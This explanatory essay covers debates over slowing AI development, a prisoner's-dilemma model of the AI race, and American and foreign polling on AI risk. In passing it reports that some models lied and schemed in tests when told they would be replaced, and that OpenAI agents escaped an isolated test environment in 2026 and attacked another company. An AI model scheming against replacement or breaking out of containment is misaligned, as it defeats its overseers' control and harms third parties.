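In his 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris set out a dilemma about who should have access to AI. One option, which he called "Let It Rip", is to spread AI's power as widely as possible. Companies would release their models for anyone to download, so that every business, laboratory and 16-year-old could use them. The result would probably be chaos, because fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons would get them too.

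The other option is "Lock It Down", in which governments allow only a few trusted organisations to run the most powerful systems. This makes misuse by outsiders harder but concentrates wealth and power. He asked whom the audience would trust with a million times more power than anyone else. This option would probably lead to dystopia, with states using AI to watch and control everybody.

He wanted a "narrow path" between the two, where "power is matched with responsibility at every level". He suggested restricting AI companions for children, making developers liable for harm their products cause, protecting whistleblowers and opposing mass surveillance.

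Tristan Harris's choice between chaos and dystopia is less rigid than Sam Harris's two doors, because he drew the options as separate axes and a society can have some of each. It could let anyone download a translation program, for example, while restricting a model that gives detailed help with dangerous viruses. It could also end up with both chaos and dystopia, with criminals using free models while three companies own all the best ones.

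Tristan Harris's proposals are sensible, but they are small compared with the danger he describes. He said that the debate about distributing power assumes people can control AI, then argued that they can't do so reliably, because some models had lied and schemed in tests when told they would be replaced. A ban on AI companions for children would not address that problem. Harris admitted that people might have to agree to look for another path before they knew what it was.

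According to a transcript of *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2025) as delivered, the speaker asked the audience who felt uncomfortable, and almost everyone raised a hand. He then asked why people were building AI this way if nobody wanted it. He answered that each developer thinks, "If I don't build it, someone else will."

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why this thought is powerful. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how highly each company rates each outcome.

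| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. They both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how companies can end up in a race that none of them wants, even if nobody running them is reckless.

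If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, A does better by pausing when B pauses, because a joint pause is worth 3. Neither company then has a reason to break the pause, so mutual restraint is stable.

Lowering the value of winning the race from 4 to 2 represents a belief that the winner might lose control of what it has built. The value falls only if the danger extends to the winner. A company that expects AI to cause fraud and unemployment among other people can still value winning at 4, but it could not enjoy the profits if the AI killed its own staff.

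The researchers' 10% would be enough to make the difference if a company took it seriously. Suppose the company rates catastrophe at −16 and thinks racing alone carries a 10% risk of it. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−16) = 2. The catastrophe would also hit a company that had paused, so a full calculation would lower the other results in which somebody races. If the risk were the same whenever somebody raced, each company's choices would be the same as they are here.

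But two companies that both believe AI is dangerous may still race if neither trusts the other to pause. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, so a race is stable too. Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will pause. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. A should therefore pause only if *p* is more than one half.

Trust becomes harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose a pause fails if even one company breaks it, and each company is independently 90% likely to keep its word. For any one of five companies, the chance that the other four will all pause is about 66% (0.9⁴). With ten companies, the chance that the other nine will all pause falls to about 39% (0.9⁹), which is too low to rely on.

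This is a good argument for what Tristan Harris calls clarity. He wants a world in which "everyone knows that everyone knows" the current path is insane, because private worry won't stop a race if each company thinks its competitors aren't worried. It also supports inspections, which give companies a reason to trust each other without having to guess what the others believe.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, thinks companies could stop without waiting for each other. According to SMARTmania, he thinks they exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem. In the game, his view would make sense if a race between two companies were so much more dangerous than one company working alone that the result was worth less than 0 to each. A company would then do better to pause even if its rival carried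 on. A company that considers itself unusually careful would probably reply that stopping would leave the lead to a less careful rival.

Governments can change the payoffs without changing anyone's beliefs. If a law reliably takes 2 points from any company that races, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff for racing together falls from 1 to −1. Pausing is then better whatever the other company does. The liability rules that Tristan Harris recommends could have this effect between two American companies, but they would do much less between an American company and a Chinese one, because no court has power over both.

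### Options between the two doors

The game, like Sam Harris's doors, has only two choices. "Stop for ever" and "don't stop for ever" cover every possibility, but the second includes more than building AI as fast as possible. People could stop for ten years, restrict some kinds of AI and allow others, or agree internationally on how fast to go. Step 7 of Sam Harris's argument leaves out all of these.

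He would probably reply that temporary limits only delay superintelligence, since any progress eventually gets there. But his own point about the aliens shows why delay can help. Suppose that superintelligence is 15 years away and the methods for making it safe are 20 years away. If we paused building more capable systems for six years and safety research continued at full speed, the safety methods would be ready first. Keeping up that speed may be difficult, because some safety problems might appear only in more capable systems. Even so, if he thinks we need time to prepare, he can't reject a pause on the grounds that it only buys time.

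He didn't really believe there were only two options. Near the end of the talk he called for something like a Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and build superintelligence in line with human interests. People could do that work behind the second door, and it would greatly change what they found there.

Harris and Raskin proposed that research continue but that companies slow the public release of large language models and show that they were safe first, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. They compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground. The comparison is apt because the 1963 test ban treaty was also a partial limit. It reduced radioactive fallout but let countries go on testing underground, and it did not end the arms race.

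A limit on public release also doesn't cover what happens inside the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part. The attack did not depend on public access to the agents. Limits on how much computing power companies use for training, or on what AI systems can do without supervision, would be more relevant to that kind of danger.

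Wanting to slow AI down is also different from wanting to stop it, although surveys sometimes combine the two. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour "slowing or stopping" development of the most advanced systems. That total includes both people who want an extra year of testing and people who want a permanent ban.

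### Whether competition undoes any limit

The main objection to all these options is that a company that slows down may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. Countries face the same problem. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* argues that companies can't slow down until their governments want them to, and that America and China are both racing to lead. Many Americans support slowing AI, and some companies paused parts of their work in 2026. But a pause by a few companies can fail as soon as one of them expects to lose too much from it.

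Tristan Harris accepts part of the objection. When Holt asked him whether it was realistic to expect a company to pause, he agreed that it wasn't realistic to ask one alone. He wanted all the companies to negotiate, as countries had over nuclear tests. In his TED talk he also cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and cooperation between the United States and China against editing the genes of human embryos.

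These examples show that countries can restrain themselves, but AI is harder, as he admits. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas a country that gives up the most powerful AI has no equivalent substitute. Nuclear explosions are also easier to detect than a computer program. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he said that building AI doesn't require uranium and compared it to calculus, which is available to everyone. But he also said that only the big companies could afford the billion-dollar computing clusters behind the leading systems. Inspectors can find clusters that large much more easily than they can track who knows how to build AI. A model is harder to control after its release. Facebook's language model leaked onto the internet within days, and nobody can call back every copy.

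Harris and Raskin argued that reckless releases would weaken American society and so help China win. They also said that the Chinese government was wary of chatbots it couldn't control, and that Chinese developers often built on models released in the United States, so slower releases there would slow them too. The last point looks weaker now. By 2025 Harris was praising the achievements of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although he criticised its approach to safety. If Chinese companies can make their own advances, American restraint needs to come with an agreement or with controls on what China can buy. Harris and Raskin said that American export controls had already been effective.

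An agreement to pause is easier to keep when the game is repeated. In the first version of the game, a company that breaks a pause gains 1 point, getting 4 instead of 3. If its rival then races in every later round, the cheater loses 2 points each time, getting 1 instead of 3. A company that expects many more rounds and cares enough about them therefore does better by keeping the agreement, unless the first cheat wins everything. Sam Harris's claim that a six-month lead is worth 500,000 years matters here because, if he were right, there would be no later rounds. If experiments, factories and customers slow the leader down, a broken agreement does less damage and the others have time to respond.

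### What the framing is good for

Sam Harris used the two doors because he thought people were reacting to AI in the wrong way. He said nobody would have enjoyed the talk if he had convinced them that their grandchildren would starve in a famine, but "death by science fiction" is fun. A forced choice makes the stakes harder to treat as entertainment. It also removes the idea that doing nothing is neutral, since anyone who refuses to choose will live with whatever the companies are building behind the second door.

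Raskin and Tristan Harris's model for this was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. Afterwards, a panel that included people who favoured more weapons debated the subject on air. Russian television showed the film in 1987, and Raskin and Harris believe it helped both countries understand what they were risking. They offered no evidence that it changed policy. But the debate was a good idea, because viewers who had just learned how bad things could get then heard people disagree about what to do. Most presentations about AI have not included a debate like this.

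The two doors in Sam Harris's talk make the stakes clear but leave out most of what people could do about them. Harris told his audience that the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". Ruth, the school cook, could reasonably infer that writing to a politician would achieve nothing. If she had heard about export controls, inspections and liability laws, she might still have been frightened, but she would have had specific policies to ask for.

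Tristan Harris makes this criticism himself, though without mentioning Sam Harris. He says that calling a path inevitable is a self-fulfilling prophecy because it makes people fatalistic, and that calling it difficult leaves room to look for another. In an interview for The Great Simplification (2026), he said that people who hear about all the risks of AI feel overwhelmed and shut down. This is his impression of audiences rather than a measurement, and some people respond to a frightening choice by acting.

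Fatalism is more dangerous in people who run AI companies. If they accept that nobody can stop the race and that a six-month lead decides everything, they have a strong reason to build superintelligence first. Sam Harris wanted his argument to make people more careful, but someone who accepts every step could use it to justify going faster.

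## What polls show about public concern

More Americans worried about AI in 2026 than were enthusiastic about it, but the size of the gap depended on how pollsters asked. For the website Our World in Data, Roser compared five surveys from that year whose respondents the pollsters had recruited at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Three of them show how much the questions differed:

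| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" for society |

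The Ipsos figures exclude people who gave milder answers. Gallup and Bentley University ran one of the other two surveys (3,270 adults, 4–11 May), in which 9% gave the positive answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran the other (1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July).

### How the answer options change the result

Pew's 9% understates the share of Americans who see something good in AI, because it leaves out the 37% who said they were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good and offered no middle answer, which helps explain why its positive share was almost four times Pew's. If Pew had dropped its middle answer and those 37% had divided evenly, 70.5% would have been concerned and 27.5% excited. The ratio of concerned to excited would have fallen from nearly six to one to less than three to one, with no change in opinion.

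YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how they felt about advances in AI, and let them select every answer that applied. The answers included "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Adding these figures together would count some people more than once.

Roser's title says that more Americans are negative "no matter how you ask", which is slightly too strong. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. People probably think of medical research more than layoffs when asked about science. But 69.5% also expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth of respondents must have expected both.

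### Why opt-in panels mislead

Roser left out opt-in polls. Pollsters can weight the answers to get the right mix of ages, sexes and education levels, but they can't be sure that a 60-year-old who answers online surveys as a hobby thinks like other 60-year-olds.

Some panel members also click through the questions without reading them. Suppose one respondent in ten chooses "yes" or "no" at random. A view held by half the public would still poll at 50%, but one held by only 2% would poll at nearly 7% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50). Opt-in polls are therefore least reliable about rare beliefs, such as Holocaust denial.

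Opt-in polls can still be useful for comparing answers within one survey, or when random samples give similar results. Several of the polls below were online, and YouGov's deserve particular caution because it describes its panel as opt-in.

### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

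Many of that 73% may, like Ruth, worry about a disaster they think is unlikely. Even a one-in-fifty chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 160 million deaths on average. Others might think a catastrophe is likely but too distant to worry them much.

A Politico poll came closer to measuring likelihood. The London firm Public First conducted it online from 13 to 15 September with 2,064 US adults. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, ten points below Quinnipiac's figure for concern. Even these answers are hard to turn into probabilities. One person might call a 10% chance of extinction moderate, while another might call it significant because so much is at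 stake.

Quinnipiac used a different question in May 2023, when it asked 1,819 adults whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (The Hill, 2023) reports that 54% chose "threaten" and 31% chose "help". People who saw a danger but expected AI to help on balance had to pick one answer in 2023, but could say they were concerned in 2026, so the rise from 54% to 73% doesn't measure how much opinion changed.

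### Misuse and machines that act alone

Most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about machines that pursue their own goals, which were the subject of the talks by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

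This also affects how to read the survival question, which didn't specify a cause. Because 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have been both concerned about survival and more worried about misuse. Some of them may have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus rather than a system that had escaped control.

People can worry more about misuse of AI and still worry about AI acting on its own. From 16 to 18 September, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about each danger separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that even more worried about people misusing it. Misuse was also the greater worry in Quinnipiac's poll, which made people choose between the two. The CBS News sample came from an opt-in panel, so the agreement between the two polls matters more than the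 exact percentages.

Other September polls measured milder concerns than fear for human survival. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The full headline of The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this harm "disaster". The figure matches Quinnipiac's, but serious harm could include mass unemployment or fraud, and a person can distrust the companies without expecting extinction.

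The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could hold this view without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

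All these polls took place during weeks of alarming news about AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, the heads of leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked another company. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown, so concern may have been higher than in a quieter month. Quinnipiac's results suggest some stability, however, since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life in September, compared with 55% in March.

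### Whether to slow down or stop

In the same poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

Support for a halt looks much higher when pollsters don't offer slowing down as an alternative:

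| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop for now, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |

Suppose everyone who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll would also have chosen Politico's pause. Reaching 48% would have taken another 18% of the public, probably from the 47% who wanted to slow down. The remaining supporters of a slowdown would then have had to choose "continue" or "don't know". This is only an illustration, because different people answered the two polls, but it shows how a two-way choice can hide what most people want.

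The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about a pause as a separate proposal. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have backed both, although the two policies differ. People who say they support a pause may mean that they want much more caution and would accept less than a complete halt.

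CBS News found that most people wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it altogether. Perhaps few of the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll want a permanent ban either, since the option they chose would let development resume after safety checks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

Some poll questions make caution very easy to choose by linking speed to mistakes. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred faster progress with mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025 gave people a better reason to choose speed, staying ahead of countries like China, but eight in ten still preferred careful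 development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Reuters and Ipsos got a similar result in September, when 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the world first.

Specific rules are even more popular. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Respondents didn't have to decide how strict the standards should be or what they would be willing to pay, so support for an actual law could be much lower.

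In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, had already reported support for a middle course. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that people didn't see stopping AI as an option but thought giving companies free rein was risky. His group wrote the questions, but Quinnipiac University's poll also found more support for slowing down than for stopping. Most Americans seem to reject both of the options Sam Harris described.

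The public is less sure who should be in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In AP-NORC's poll, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

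### Where AI ranks among other problems

None of these polls show where AI ranks among national problems, because they all asked about AI specifically instead of asking people to name the country's main problem in their own words.

A Quinnipiac poll of voters comes closer to measuring political importance. Nearly three-quarters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But voters were comparing imaginary candidates who differed only on AI. Real candidates also differ on taxes, health care and immigration, and those issues may lead a voter who likes guardrails to choose a candidate who opposes them.

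Public concern about AI is also split among problems that compete for attention. In AP-NORC's poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines kill people, and said there was nothing he could do to control what happened. A politician who wanted his vote would probably do better to talk about job losses from self-driving trucks than about superintelligence.

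Data centres are a more immediate issue for many people because companies want to build them nearby. In the Quinnipiac poll that WSHU describes, nearly three-quarters of voters opposed allowing one in their community. Their reasons included noise, energy use and environmental damage. A candidate could therefore win votes by opposing a data centre without having a policy on extinction.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

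In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and company heads signed it.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities put the statement to Americans that year, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2023) reports that 70% agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute. The 11-point gap between polls taken within a few months of each other suggests that no single poll should be treated as exact.

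Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. This time 31.2% disagreed. The researchers sorted the reasons these people wrote down into themes, and one answer could fit several themes:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
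| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI will bring benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was about how high a priority AI should be, not whether it is dangerous. Many people objected to putting AI beside nuclear war, and others named problems that the statement left out, especially climate change. Some of them might still support safety rules for AI. The statement combines a claim that the risk exists with a claim about its importance, so people who accept only the first have good reason to disagree.

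Some respondents thought AI could never escape control because it can do only what people program it to do. The boat-racing system that went round in circles is a good counterexample, because nobody programmed it to avoid finishing the race. Others pointed out that AI couldn't cause extinction now and thought this was enough reason not to worry. Sam Harris's story about aliens who will arrive in 50 years addresses that view, though it won't persuade someone who thinks there will be plenty of time to prepare later.

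Only two of the people who rejected the statement objected that AI has no physical body. Far more asked why AI should come before other problems. Yudkowsky answered a question about AI's lack of a body after his TED talk, but a speaker who explains in detail how software could build a virus may be answering an objection that few of these people have.

Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the difference could be due to chance. People also don't always know why they hold a view, and some may have thought of a reason only when asked for one. The answers are also three years old, and fewer people might say that AI isn't a threat yet now that AI agents have attacked a real company, in 2026.

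### Party, age, sex and income

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the difference is usually smaller when pollsters ask about fear than when they ask about policy:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI will threaten humanity's future (UMass Amherst, April 2025) | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
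| Government should regulate AI strictly (UMass Amherst, April 2025) | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Pause AI development (Politico, September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac, 2026) | 85% | 55% | 30 |

Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so Republicans may hear a question about its pace partly as a question about him. But similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should make human control a priority.

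The party gap is smaller than the disagreement within each party. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters called the risk "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters.

In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) go further and say the parties agree on regulation. In their UMass Amherst poll, party made no significant difference once they accounted for race, income, ideology and other characteristics. But conservatives are much more likely to be Republicans, so accounting for ideology removes part of the difference between the parties. Majorities of both parties want strict regulation, and a 12-point gap is small by American standards, but the parties don't quite agree.

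Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more likely to think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports this as a belief that the technology "should be slowed", which is a different claim, since someone could dislike the pace but want to keep up with China. In a 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, however, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too quickly.

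The Axios Harris poll doesn't fit either pattern, since 91% of baby boomers, 74% of Generation Z and only 63% of millennials preferred companies to go slowly. CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age. These differences may come partly from the small number of people polled in each age group. A poll of 1,000 people might include 200 under 30, and the margin of error for 200 people is about seven points even in a perfect random sample. The questions also differ, which matters because a student can like using a chatbot while fearing what the next generation of AI will do to her career.

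The pattern for women is more consistent. They were more likely than men to say AI was moving too fast in the 2026 Fox News poll, and more likely to prefer careful development in the December 2025 one. Rethink Priorities found that women were more likely to expect harm from AI and more supportive of a pause. Most of the best-known speakers on existential risk, however, are men.

Income seems to affect which problems with AI people worry about. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and those with higher incomes as a benefit. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*, which draws on polls from 2026, reports that 55% of people in households earning $50,000 or less worried that AI would replace their jobs. Yet in the December Fox News poll, voters earning $50,000 or more were more likely than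 poorer voters to expect AI to increase inequality (49% against 37%). People can expect AI to increase inequality without being among those who lose out. These results don't show whether richer or poorer people worry more about extinction.

### Comparing countries

In a Russian poll, the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% called them somewhat justified. The newspaper describes this as more than 60%, but the two figures add up to 59%. Another 31% considered the fears exaggerated, and 10% found the question hard to answer.

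The Russian poll's 59% and Quinnipiac's 73% don't show that Russians are less worried than Americans, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked people about their own concern, while the Russian poll asked whether a fear was reasonable. Losing control of AI is also different from humanity dying out. Translation makes the comparison harder still, because the Russian word *opaseniya* can mean "fears" or "concerns", and an English speaker might accept that a concern is justified but hesitate to say the same of a fear.

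The share of Russians who called the fears justified rose with age, from 49% among those aged 18 to 29 to 68% among those over 60. AP-NORC's result on pace showed the opposite age pattern, but older people who answer online surveys may differ from those who rarely use the internet. The Russian poll's published margin of error, 2.31 points, doesn't account for this problem, since it matches what the standard formula gives for a simple random sample of 1,800 people. AP-NORC gives a wider margin of 2.9 points, even though its sample was larger and recruited at random, because weighting the answers adds uncertainty.

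Surveys that ask the same question in many countries make better comparisons possible, but they don't always measure concern. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, published a study of 17 countries in February 2023 in which 71% of people thought regulation of AI was necessary. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) gives the shares who were confident in their government's ability to regulate it:

| Country | Confident in government regulation of AI |
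|---|---|
| China | 86% |
| India | 70% |
| Singapore | 60% |
| United States | 49% |
| Japan | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 45% |

A low figure could come from worry about AI or from distrust of politicians in general. Some people in China may also be reluctant to criticise their government in a survey. In India, many people have limited internet access, so an online sample would tend to overrepresent urban and more educated people. The differences between these countries are therefore weak evidence of how much their people fear AI.

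## Whether concern has risen with exposure to talks and films

Monmouth University finished polling 1,005 American adults by phone on 2 April 2015, 25 days before the first of the well-known talks, Bostrom's TED talk, went online. Of those adults, 44% were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The talks can't have caused that worry, although films and newspapers might have.

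Monmouth put the same question to 805 adults in the last week of January 2023. By then TED had released the talks by Bostrom, Sam Harris, Russell and Tegmark, and the public had been using ChatGPT for two months. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that worry about extinction had risen by 11 points, while other opinions of AI had hardly moved:

| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
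| Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good to society | 42% | 41% |
| Machines that think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| They would hurt people's quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |

Monmouth's margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023 accounts for weighting, but its margin of 3.1 points for 2015 does not. If the 2015 margin were adjusted similarly, the margin on the 11-point change would be about 8 points, so the rise was probably real but may have been as small as 3 points.

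The talks were mostly about extinction, and that is the only worry that grew, as we would expect if the talks had persuaded people. But ChatGPT could have produced the same pattern. In 2015, most Americans already expected thinking machines to lead to job losses, whereas a program that writes essays might have made a machine takeover easier to imagine. Monmouth's two polls are almost eight years apart, so we can't tell from them whether worry grew steadily as the talks spread or jumped in the two months between ChatGPT's release and the second poll.

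The breakdown by awareness is a better reason to doubt that talks caused most of the rise in worry. In 2015, 44% of people who had heard a lot about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If each group's level of worry had stayed the same, the spread of awareness would have left the national figure at about 43% in 2023 (0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47). The actual figure was 55%, and Monmouth again found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little or nothing. Worry had therefore risen even among Americans who had heard little or nothing about AI, few of whom are likely to have watched a TED talk about it.

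Optimism about AI had also fallen before the talks. In 1987, 20% of Americans told another pollster, Cambridge Reports, that AI would do more good than harm. By April 2015, only 11% said so. The share expecting more harm than good was 39% in 1987, close to what Monmouth found in both of its polls.

### The jump in 2023

Pew's question about AI in daily life allows a closer look at when opinion moved. Pew Research Center (2026) lists six readings of the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited:

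| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all the rise came in less than eight months. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release had no large immediate effect on concern, though most people had not yet tried the program.

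Several public warnings about AI appeared before Pew asked again. Bankless released its interview with Yudkowsky in February 2023, and Harris and Raskin released *The A.I. Dilemma* in March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, for at least six months. Its signatories included Bengio, Russell and Musk, and newspapers around the world covered it. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May, and TED released Yudkowsky's talk on 11 July, less than three weeks before Pew's interviews began.

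Two readings can't separate the effects of so many events, which also influenced each other. ChatGPT gave people a reason to worry about AI, podcasters a reason to book guests on the subject, and journalists a reason to report the letter. Even if no podcast had changed anyone's mind, the number of podcasts about AI risk would still have risen along with concern.

After August 2023, Pew's figure stayed within two points for almost three years. During that time Bartlett released his interviews with Hinton, Yampolskiy and Bengio, AI in Context released its film about *AI 2027*, and *The AI Doc* reached cinemas and streaming services. If presentations like these were a major cause of general concern, we would expect concern to have kept rising as their audiences grew. They may have kept it from falling, since people often worry less about a technology as they get used to it. Pew's question is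 also about AI in daily life, and people can come to fear extinction without changing how they feel about using a chatbot at work.

Total concern has been flat, but it has kept rising among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among those under 30 reached 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years. Jobs are a more obvious explanation for this difference than podcasts, although younger people are also more likely to get news from podcasts. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

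### Concern about extinction fell and then recovered

Twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. No earlier poll used the same wording, so we can't tell how much the letter contributed. In another poll that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

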